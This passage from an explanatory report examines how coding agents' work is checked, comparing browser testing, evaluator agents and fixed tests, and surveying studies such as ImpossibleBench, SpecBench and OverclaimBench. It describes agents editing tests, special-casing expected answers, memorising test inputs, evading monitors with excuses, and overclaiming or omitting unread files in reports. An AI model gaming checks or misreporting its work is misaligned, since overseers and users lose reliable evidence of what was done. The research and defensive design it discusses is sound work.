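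Extra computation is again a possible explanation. With Sonnet, the whole-project version used 1.5 million more tokens per application than the baseline, and the agentic version used 4.0 million more. Liang and colleagues did not include a baseline that used as many tokens rereading and revising the code without a browser.

The Qwen results suggest that computation isn't the whole explanation. When Qwen tested its own work, the incremental version used 6.0 million extra tokens per application and produced no statistically significant gain. With Sonnet as the tester, the same version used 2.2 million extra tokens and gained 9.4 points, although the evidence for that gain is only suggestive (*p* = 0.056). The agentic version also gained 9.4 points with Sonnet's feedback, a statistically significant result. More accurate feedback helped more than extra rounds of poor feedback. Sonnet is also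 a stronger model, so its reports may have helped with debugging as well as describing what it observed.

Qwen often reported its own mistakes as application faults. It would find a button in the accessibility tree, write an instruction that didn't match it, and report that the button had failed. In one case, the same mistake used up all five rounds. The incremental version abandoned 48.8% of features with Qwen as tester and 12.1% with Sonnet.

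A false alarm leads the agent to change working code, which can introduce new faults. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Liang and colleagues that false alarms are "conservative but safe". They tested the testing agent on ten small applications, each with a working version and a broken one. It correctly reported a fault in all 20 checks of the broken versions, but also did so in five of the 20 checks of the working versions. In one false alarm, it looked for a calculator button called "Add" when the label was "+". The results on the broken versions are limited evidence of reliability, because the faults were as obvious as a missing button. Even for faults that simple, no misses in 20 checks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

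Repairs can also undo earlier progress. In the whole-project version with MiniMax, the score fell from one round to the next at least once in 14 of the 20 applications, and the average score peaked in the third round. An agent should save each version that passes its checks so it can return to the best one, as WebGen-Agent does.

### CATTest: finding bugs without a checklist

WebGen-Bench supplies a list of things to test. A shop owner usually doesn't, so an agent also has to notice faults nobody has described. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with CATTest, a set of 102 web applications built by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

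The applications involve complicated actions such as dragging objects and rotating a view. People used each application and listed its bugs, then reproduced every bug by hand while Claude Code examined the source. The researchers also ran several strong models as testers and confirmed any new bugs the models found, continuing until new reports were all false or duplicates. This makes the list unusually thorough, though it may slightly favour models that resemble the ones that helped compile it.

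The model being tested received a description of the application's features and a screenshot. It then wrote Playwright scripts to explore the application for up to 250 turns. After every turn, the harness returned the script's output and a new screenshot, and it kept only the latest screenshot in the history to save context. The model could ask for the accessibility tree separately. At the end, it submitted a verdict and a list of bugs.

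The table shows the best seven of the 17 models. The first score is the average share of an application's known bugs that the model found, and the second is the average share of the model's reports that matched a known bug.

| Model | Known bugs found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
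| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.8 | 29.4 |

The other ten models found between 14.7 and 24.7. They were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5V-Turbo, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Lite, and Qwen3.5 Plus, 27B and 9B.

Even these scores overstate the weaker models' performance. The published verdicts imply that 23 of the 102 applications have no known bugs, and a model gets full marks for such an application if it reports nothing. A model that never reported a bug would score 22.5 in both columns, and five of the 17 models found fewer bugs than a score of 22.5 suggests. The scoring makes little difference for Claude Opus 4.7, which found about 41% of the known bugs in the applications that had any.

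Judging whether an application has a fault is much easier than finding the fault. GPT-5.4 correctly rejected 74 of the 79 faulty applications but scored only 17.6 for finding the bugs. A model that rejected every application would have been right 77% of the time, so an agent's "not ready" is worth little unless it comes with a fault that someone can reproduce.

Hong and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 different ways of testing:

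| Method | Known bugs found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright scripts in the browser | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Mouse and keyboard, using screen positions | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Reading the code in Claude Code, no browser | 35.9 | 10.6 |

Models found almost as many bugs by reading the code as by using the browser, but only about one in ten of their reports from reading the code was correct. The browser helped mainly by letting the model discard wrong suspicions. For a real project, it seems sensible to read the code to find possible bugs and then use the browser to confirm them. Some of the "incorrect" reports may be real bugs missing from the list, while others are matters of taste. For example, one model reported a background animation that kept playing after a game had ended, which Hong and colleagues consider normal.

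The paper concludes that models that can write code prefer scripts to single actions, but the evidence comes from two models that behaved differently. When Claude Opus 4.7 could use either, it mostly wrote scripts and needed fewer calls. The weaker GLM-5V-Turbo mostly used single actions such as clicks. A harness should probably offer both, since a script is efficient only if the model can write one that works.

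The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026. GPT-5.5 found more than twice as many bugs as GPT-5.4, and newer models may well have improved on it by a similar amount.

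## Who should judge the work: the agent, a second agent or fixed tests

Browser checks and tests produce evidence, but something still has to decide whether the work is finished. In the basic loop, the agent that did the work decides. A second agent, called an evaluator, can decide instead, or the harness can require a fixed set of tests to pass.

### Why an agent is a weak judge of its own work

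An agent's check often contains the same mistake as its work. Suppose a shop's discount codes don't apply to gift cards, but the agent doesn't know this. It writes code that takes 10% off the whole order and a test that expects the same result, so the test passes. Checking again won't help, because the agent will compare the code with the same wrong belief. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) gives this as a reason why a feature can be broken even though its unit tests pass.

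Agents also rate their own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models repair SWE-bench bugs and rate each repair's correctness from 0 to 10. When a model saw the repair in a fresh conversation, as part of the user's message, it rated a randomly chosen correct repair above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its repair in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it rated it in the same response. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of incorrect repairs.

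The bias appeared when the code was already part of the model's side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Reviewing the code in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy improvement, even with the same model. But a reviewer that lacks the same information can still make the same mistake. If it hasn't seen the gift-card rule, it will approve the wrong discount too, so it needs the owner's requirements as well as the code.

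### What each arrangement costs

| Judge | Strength | Weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Already knows the project | Repeats its own mistakes and rates them leniently | More calls in a long conversation |
| An evaluator | Starts fresh and can judge things like layout | Can be lenient or raise false alarms | A second conversation, plus any repairs |
| Fixed tests | Quick, with a repeatable verdict | Cover only what someone wrote down | Writing and maintaining them |

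Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that a model's verdicts vary between runs, and that developers need to calibrate them against human judgments.

An evaluator can cost less than self-review. If checking the shop repair takes eight calls, each adding 1,500 tokens as before, the original agent processes 226,000 input tokens, because every call includes the whole conversation so far, including the twelve-call repair. An evaluator that starts with a 5,000-token prompt processes 82,000. With caching, the two checks cost as much as about 36,400 and 26,000 ordinary tokens. The evaluator loses this advantage if it needs many extra calls to learn how the project works. It also becomes expensive when its complaints lead to repeated repairs.

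### Anthropic's game maker

In March 2026 Anthropic described an experiment that used three agents to build whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification. A generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator tried out the running application and reported faults.

Before each stage of coding, called a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed what "done" meant. For the discount code, such an agreement might look like this:

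- A $50.00 cart falls to $45.00 after a customer enters SAVE10 and presses "Apply".
- Pressing "Apply" twice doesn't take off 10% twice.
- An expired code leaves the total unchanged and shows a message.
- Gift cards stay at full price.
- The stored order and the invoice match the total on the page.

The owner should read the list too, since two agents can agree on the wrong rule. In this case, the owner could spot a missing line about gift cards before the agent wrote any code.

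Anthropic tested the system, using Claude Opus 4.5, on a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned the request into 16 features and ten sprints. The agreement for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator clicked through the program, tested its server and database, and graded each sprint. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

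Some of these faults would be easy to miss in a quick look. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* describes a tool for filling rectangles that placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The code to fill the rectangle existed, but nothing called it. The paper also describes a request to reorder animation frames that failed because the server tried to read "reorder" as a frame number.

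*Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* reports that a single agent given the same request took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although the character could overlap with a platform and one wall was too high to jump over.

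This comparison used one run of each system, and it can't show how much the evaluator contributed because the larger system also had a planner, a design guide, criteria agreed in advance and over 20 times the budget. A single agent with $200 might have found the broken controls too. The criteria alone may also have helped. In a related experiment on page design, Anthropic gave the generator four grading criteria, and its first attempts were better than the unprompted baseline before the evaluator gave any feedback.

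Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious paths. The engineer repeatedly read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions. After several rounds, the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

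The evaluator mattered less once Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. The new model could work for over two hours without sprints, so Anthropic removed them and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense for tasks the model already handled reliably, but it still helped on harder work. In a $124 build of a music-production program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button changed state without recording anything.

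### The ten-point gain from a separate grader

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, a separate grader with a written list of criteria raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

It isn't clear how much of this came from having a separate grader. The page Osmani links to, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, credits the improvement to the product as a whole and describes Claude as evaluating itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a separate grader with its own context window and reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. But the agent with the grader also had written criteria and further attempts after a rejection. A fairer test would give both agents the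 same criteria and number of attempts, and change only who applied the criteria. Anthropic also sells the product and measured these gains on its own benchmarks.

Together with the self-rating results, this is reasonable evidence for using a separate grader on hard tasks, though it only weakly supports any specific estimate of the gain.

### Three kinds of test

Osmani recommends three kinds of test for agents.

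**End-to-end tests** are the first choice if a team can have only one kind. For the shop, a test might put a $50 item in the cart, enter SAVE10, pay with a test card, and check that both the confirmation page and the stored order show $45. This test would have exposed both faults in the original repair and shown which step failed, which is more useful to an agent than a message such as "timeout after 30 seconds". End-to-end tests are slower than unit tests and more likely to fail by chance, so Osmani suggests keeping a small set for the most important tasks.

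**Property tests** check a rule against many generated inputs. Here is one for the shop, using the JavaScript library fast-check:

```js
fc.assert(fc.property(
  fc.array(fc.record({ price: fc.integer({ min: 0, max: 1000 }) })),
  fc.constantFrom("SAVE10", ""),
  (items, code) => {
    const total = orderTotal(items, code);
    return total >= 0 && total <= sumPrices(items);
  }
));
```

The rule is that a total can't be negative or exceed the sum of the prices. The library generates carts, checks the rule against them, and reduces any failure to a simple example. If `discountRate` returned 10 instead of 0.10, the library might report a single $1 item with a total of −$9. The agent has less influence over the examples this way, although it may still choose the rule. A function that ignores the discount code never breaks this rule, so the rule would not have caught the original bug, and the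 shop still needs the test that expects $45.

Agents can also work out for themselves what to test. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers what should always be true of a piece of code and then tests whether it is. The agent found real bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy and Pandas, but the researchers had to validate its reports extensively by hand.

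**Differential tests** run an old and a new version of the code on the same inputs and compare the results. If an agent rewrites the shop's pricing code to make it faster, the test could calculate the totals of last month's orders with both versions. Any difference is either a bug or an intended change. This works well for rewrites but badly for bug fixes, because the old version is wrong. If the shop had run this test on the discount fix, every order with a valid code would have counted as a failure. Osmani recommends keeping a list of approved differences for such cases.

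### How fixed tests fail

A test can fail by chance even when the code is correct. If a suite has 20 end-to-end tests and each one fails this way 2% of the time, the suite will fail in about a third of runs. Osmani warns that agents learn from unreliable tests to run them again instead of fixing the code. That habit can hide real faults. If a fault breaks the checkout on half of all attempts, an agent that runs the test up to three times will get at least one pass 87.5% of the time.

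Tests can also reject good work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks in which the agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a working script and still fail.

A more serious problem is that tests may cover too little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a data-file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification already required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

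Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

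*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. That seems too broad, because a careful programmer who tested each feature separately but never together could leave the same kind of gap. The memorised table is clearly hacking, but many of the other failures may be ordinary bugs. Either way, some tests should combine features. For example, a shop that offers free shipping from $50 should test what happens when SAVE10 brings a $50 order down to $45.

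### ImpossibleBench: when the agent games the tests

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent solved a problem or only satisfied the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by changing tests so that they contradict the written task. An agent cannot pass these tests honestly, so every pass is counted as cheating.

The benchmark changes the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one. In the shop example, the test would expect $44 when the specification requires $45. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same order has to come to both $45 and $44. The benchmark has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench and 103 shorter ones from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and each task comes in both versions. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification, leave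 the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the answer it expected.
- They changed what "equal" meant, so that a comparison succeeded whatever the value.
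- They stored information between calls, so that the same input could produce different answers.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the conflicting tasks. Making the tests read-only therefore helped more with Claude Opus 4.1 than with OpenAI's models. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

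Letting agents end the task by asking for human help sharply reduced cheating by some models. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter prompts also reduced cheating. On the shorter conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one. Wording alone was far less effective in large projects, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time despite a similarly strict prompt.

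A second agent was an unreliable safeguard. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to spot cheating in the transcripts, and the models caught 86–89% of cases on the shorter tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the monitor accepted an agent's excuse that behaviour contradicting the task was for "backward compatibility". Khullar and colleagues' near-perfect results with fresh reviews probably overstate how well an evaluator would handle code written to satisfy a bad test.

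#### Newer results

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
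| Kimi K3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |

The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying the specification took priority, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts. Many of them had probably resolved an unclear instruction in favour of the tests. I would still count special-casing a wrong answer as a failure, but it is easy to prevent on small tasks.

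*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the test openly. CheatBench's own software tasks are solvable, and an agent is counted as cheating if it looks for the existing fix in the project's history. Across nine agents, the cheating rate on these tasks ranged from 0% to 68%. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on them, but its cheating score across all ten of the benchmark's categories was 72%, so not cheating on one kind of task is little evidence of how an agent will behave on another.

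Agents cheat less often when they have less reason to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of tool-use runs, on tasks that several of the models usually completed. These tasks are probably closer to everyday work than those in ImpossibleBench, although the models tested are older.

For a bug fix, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends saving a test that fails because of the bug before the agent starts the repair, then blocking edits to the test files. This simple precaution avoids much of the risk, and the harness can enforce the block, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The agent could still write code that only handles the tested case, so it is worth hiding another test from it, such as one that checks that an $80 cart comes to $72.

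### Choosing an arrangement

Fixed tests should come first wherever someone can state the right answer, because they are cheap to repeat. An evaluator is worth adding when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *E*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error the tests miss, *c* is the share of such errors the evaluator catches, *L* is the loss if nobody notices, and *E* is the cost of the evaluation, including time spent on false alarms.

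Suppose the tests miss an error in 4% of changes to the checkout, an evaluator catches half of these, and a wrong total costs the shop $500 in refunds. The evaluator saves an average of $10 per change, so it is easily worth $2. If a stronger model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the saving falls to 50 cents and the same evaluator is no longer worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and few teams know their own, but rough guesses are enough for most choices:

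| | An undetected error is cheap to fix | An undetected error is costly or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent usually does this kind of task well** | Fixed tests, which the agent runs itself | Tests the agent can't edit, plus approval by a person |
| **The task is near the limit of what the agent can do** | Fixed tests and an evaluator | Criteria agreed in advance, protected tests, an evaluator and approval by a person |

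If no test can check a result, such as how a page looks, an evaluator agent or a person has to judge it, even when the task is easy.

After automated checks and AI review, the Claude Code team also decides how much human approval a change needs based on its risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) reports that the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reversed changes. That target is sensible for faults that show up quickly, but riskier for something like a small overcharge, which could go unnoticed for months.

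Any setup with an evaluator also needs a limit on the number of rounds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a code change at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. UT Austin's lecture slides *Models should verify each other* advise setting a limit in advance and passing the decision to a person if the evidence is still inconclusive by then.

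## Reporting what was done

When the loop ends, the agent writes a message about its work, and most people accept or reject the work based on that message. At the earlier rate, a run of 200 calls leaves a transcript of about 305,000 tokens, or 1.2 million characters. That is about the length of two novels, and few people will read that much to check a bug fix. Agents depend on these reports too. An agent that resumes a long task in a fresh context window starts from progress notes, and an agent that delegates to subagents (separate agents with their own conversations) usually gets back only their summaries.

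A bad report is a different problem from bad work. Suppose the shop's agent stops after its test passes and never opens the cart page, which still shows $50.00. The work has failed whatever the agent writes next, and it could write any of these:

| Report | Kind |
|---|---|
| "The pricing function is fixed and its test passes. I haven't opened the cart page, so the discount may still not work there." | Honest report of unfinished work |
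| "I fixed the pricing function, and its test passes." | Silent omission |
| "I fixed the pricing function and checked the cart page, which now shows $45.00." | Overclaim |

The last report contradicts the transcript, which contains no browser call. Even if the page worked, the report would be an overclaim, because the agent never made the check it described. The report with the omission contains no false sentence, but an owner who asked for a working discount code would probably take it to mean the job was finished.

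### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tests how accurately agents report what they have read. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: a security audit, a review of server configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Each task has 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. The agent writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped its review.

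The measure works as follows:

1. A program finds the lines that occur in only one of the task's files.
2. It searches the transcript for them. A file counts as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent, or one of its subagents, in a tool result.
3. If any file is untouched, a judge model compares the brief with the list of untouched files. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out or claimed to have read everything.

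Only step 3 involves judgment. When Smyth and colleagues repeated that step eight times, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent didn't touch every file. The reports on 622 of those runs (80.4%) were misleading, 409 because of overclaims and 213 because of omissions. The table gives numbers of runs, out of 40 for Gemini and 100 for every other model.

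| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Omitted it | Overclaimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
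| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Being thorough and reporting gaps honestly seem to be separate traits. GPT-5.6 Sol touched every file about as often as Claude Opus 5, but reported a gap in only 3 of 59 incomplete runs, compared with 25 of 61 for Opus 5. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but mostly left the gap out of its report. Some of these differences may come from the harness, because the GPT, Grok and Gemini models ran in their own companies' products while the other seven ran in Claude Code.

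The worst overclaims are plainly false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. A true statement can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. It had left 85 files unopened and missed two of the four planted defects.

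Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. (The paper's discussion presents the 1.8 as the increased chance of missing at least one defect, but it comes from counts of individual defects.) Agents mostly missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they made a false claim. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot, but a reader who knows that a review is incomplete can ask for the rest.

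#### Whether selective reading explains the results

An experienced reviewer might not open all 221 files either. It can be sensible to read the code that handles money and search the rest for risky patterns. Claude Opus 5 did this in one run and reported reading about 100 files in full and covering the other 120 or so with targeted searches. The judge counted this as an admission. The measure is also lenient, since one line is enough for a file to count as touched. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 files, though it had received only 57% of the lines. The benchmark did not count this as an overclaim because the model had touched every file.

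The objection is stronger against the 67.9% figure than the 80.4% figure. Smyth and colleagues say the agents were asked to review every file, but they don't print the task prompts, so it is unclear how plainly the prompts required this. A second experiment suggests that the wording matters. In half of its runs, the prompt told agents not to use subagents and to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself." Claude Opus 5 hadn't used subagents in the main experiment, so the ban should have changed nothing, but the number of its runs that touched every file rose from 39 to 72 out of 100. The added sentence may have made it clearer that all the files mattered, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

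But selective reading doesn't justify a misleading report, because the prompt asked agents to state their scope. Leaving omissions aside, agents made explicit false claims in 409 of the 1,140 runs (36%).

In the other half of the second experiment, agents had to use subagents. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. A user would still be better off, because the total number of misleading reports fell by a third, from 276 to 183. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have been the harder ones, which would make the two percentages hard to compare.

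These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied everyday work instead. They compared 435 agent reports with the records that preceded them, using SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and two or more in 100 of those. Besides overclaims, "unfaithful" covers mistaken technical explanations and statements that the records merely fail to support.

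To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that all changes were in place, but it had edited a form the page didn't fully rely on |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
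| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy because of a health check on the old one |

These shares include only mistakes that users noticed. Faulty explanations could be more common than their share in the table, since users may have no way to recognise them.

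An agent can do real work and still report the result incorrectly. In one case, a developer wanted changes merged into a pull request, a proposed code change that other people can review. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done." But the pull request followed a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had created a new branch in the main copy. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, then discovered that it was using the wrong copy. It pushed the merged changes to the right one and confirmed that the pull request now contained them with no conflicts. Checking the pull request before the first report would have caught the mistake.

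Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. The recorded time excludes the user's reading and testing, but the time and message counts both include finishing or repairing the work, which the user would have needed even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions, though some were probably reacting to broken software rather than the false claim.

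#### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the earlier records. Its instructions are based on the categories above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

The published rates imply these counts for 484 unfaithful claims and 1,872 sound ones:

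| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 (87.0%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| Simple request | 289 (59.7%) | 78 (4.2%) |

That is accurate enough to be useful for review. In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the simple request missed. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a file because nobody had confirmed it existed. A standard installation command normally creates that file, and the researchers accepted the successful installation as enough evidence.

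The test covers only claims that the researchers had listed and could judge true or false, so it doesn't show how many other false statements both methods missed. FaithDetector also used a more structured procedure than the simple request, so the categories may explain only part of its better result. A detector like this should send doubtful claims to a person or back to the agent rather than make the final decision.

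### Claims of completion and missing obstacles

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. Agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden test cases, but the records contradicted only 6 of the 42 final reports on these projects and 3 of the 19 on projects to improve an existing agent. A coding agent could report its work accurately even when the result failed the hidden cases, because it hadn't seen those failures. In eleven of the projects built from scratch, the last score on the visible examples was at least 90, while the hidden scores averaged 9.9, so an agent could truthfully have reported success on the visible examples.

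The agents they built also made false reports. Of 33 extended agents that the coding agents delivered, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or saved data contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case and still declared its run complete. Checking the coding agent's final report carefully wouldn't protect the user, because the delivered agent can produce a new false report every time it runs.

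Omissions remain a problem in newer models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests, these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to report an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging because anyone who writes an agent's instructions can try the same thing. For the shop, the instruction could be: "List every check you could not run and every file you could not find." The improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than usual. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

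### Why agents misreport their work

The leading explanation is that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. If a grader sees only the final message, a model that read 100 files and searched the other 121 may score better by claiming it read all 221. Training would then make such false reports more likely, even if nobody intended this and the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its 2025 model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing people without a matching gain in correctness. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to predict the results of tool calls learned to insert assurances of success. A judge gave it higher scores, but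 its predictions were no more accurate.

A false report can also come from a habit that was harmless in training. On short tasks, an agent may always read every file and always report that it did, so training doesn't teach it to make the report only when it's true. The problem appears only when a task is so long that the agent skips some files but still reports reading them all. Giving a whole run a single score can also reward a false sentence along with the good work around it.

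OverclaimBench can't separate these explanations, because Smyth and colleagues tested only finished models. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, grading the first on its final report alone and the second on how well its report matched the transcript. If the rewards cause the overclaiming, the first copy should overclaim more.

OpenAI tried to remedy the problem in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. This doesn't prove that the training failed, since there is no version without it for comparison. The training may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one.

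Rewards for honest reporting could also lead an agent to claim very little, because this avoids losing points for false statements. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides progress. Graders should give the work the same score in all three cases, but give full marks for reporting only to the accurate report.

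### A report that links claims to evidence

Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version of the work, the conditions of each check, the record that supports each claim and anything still unverified. For the finished shop repair, such a report might look like this:

```
SAVE10 now takes 10% off the total on the cart page.
Version: commit 4f2c1a9, tested on a local copy of the shop

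1. The pricing function now applies the discount.
   Diff: src/pricing.js, line 15
2. The checkout script now reads the "discount-code" field.
   Diff: src/checkout.js, line 31
3. A $50 order with SAVE10 comes to $45.
   Command: node --test test/discount.test.js
   Result: 1 passed, 0 failed
4. The cart shows $45.00 after a click on "Apply".
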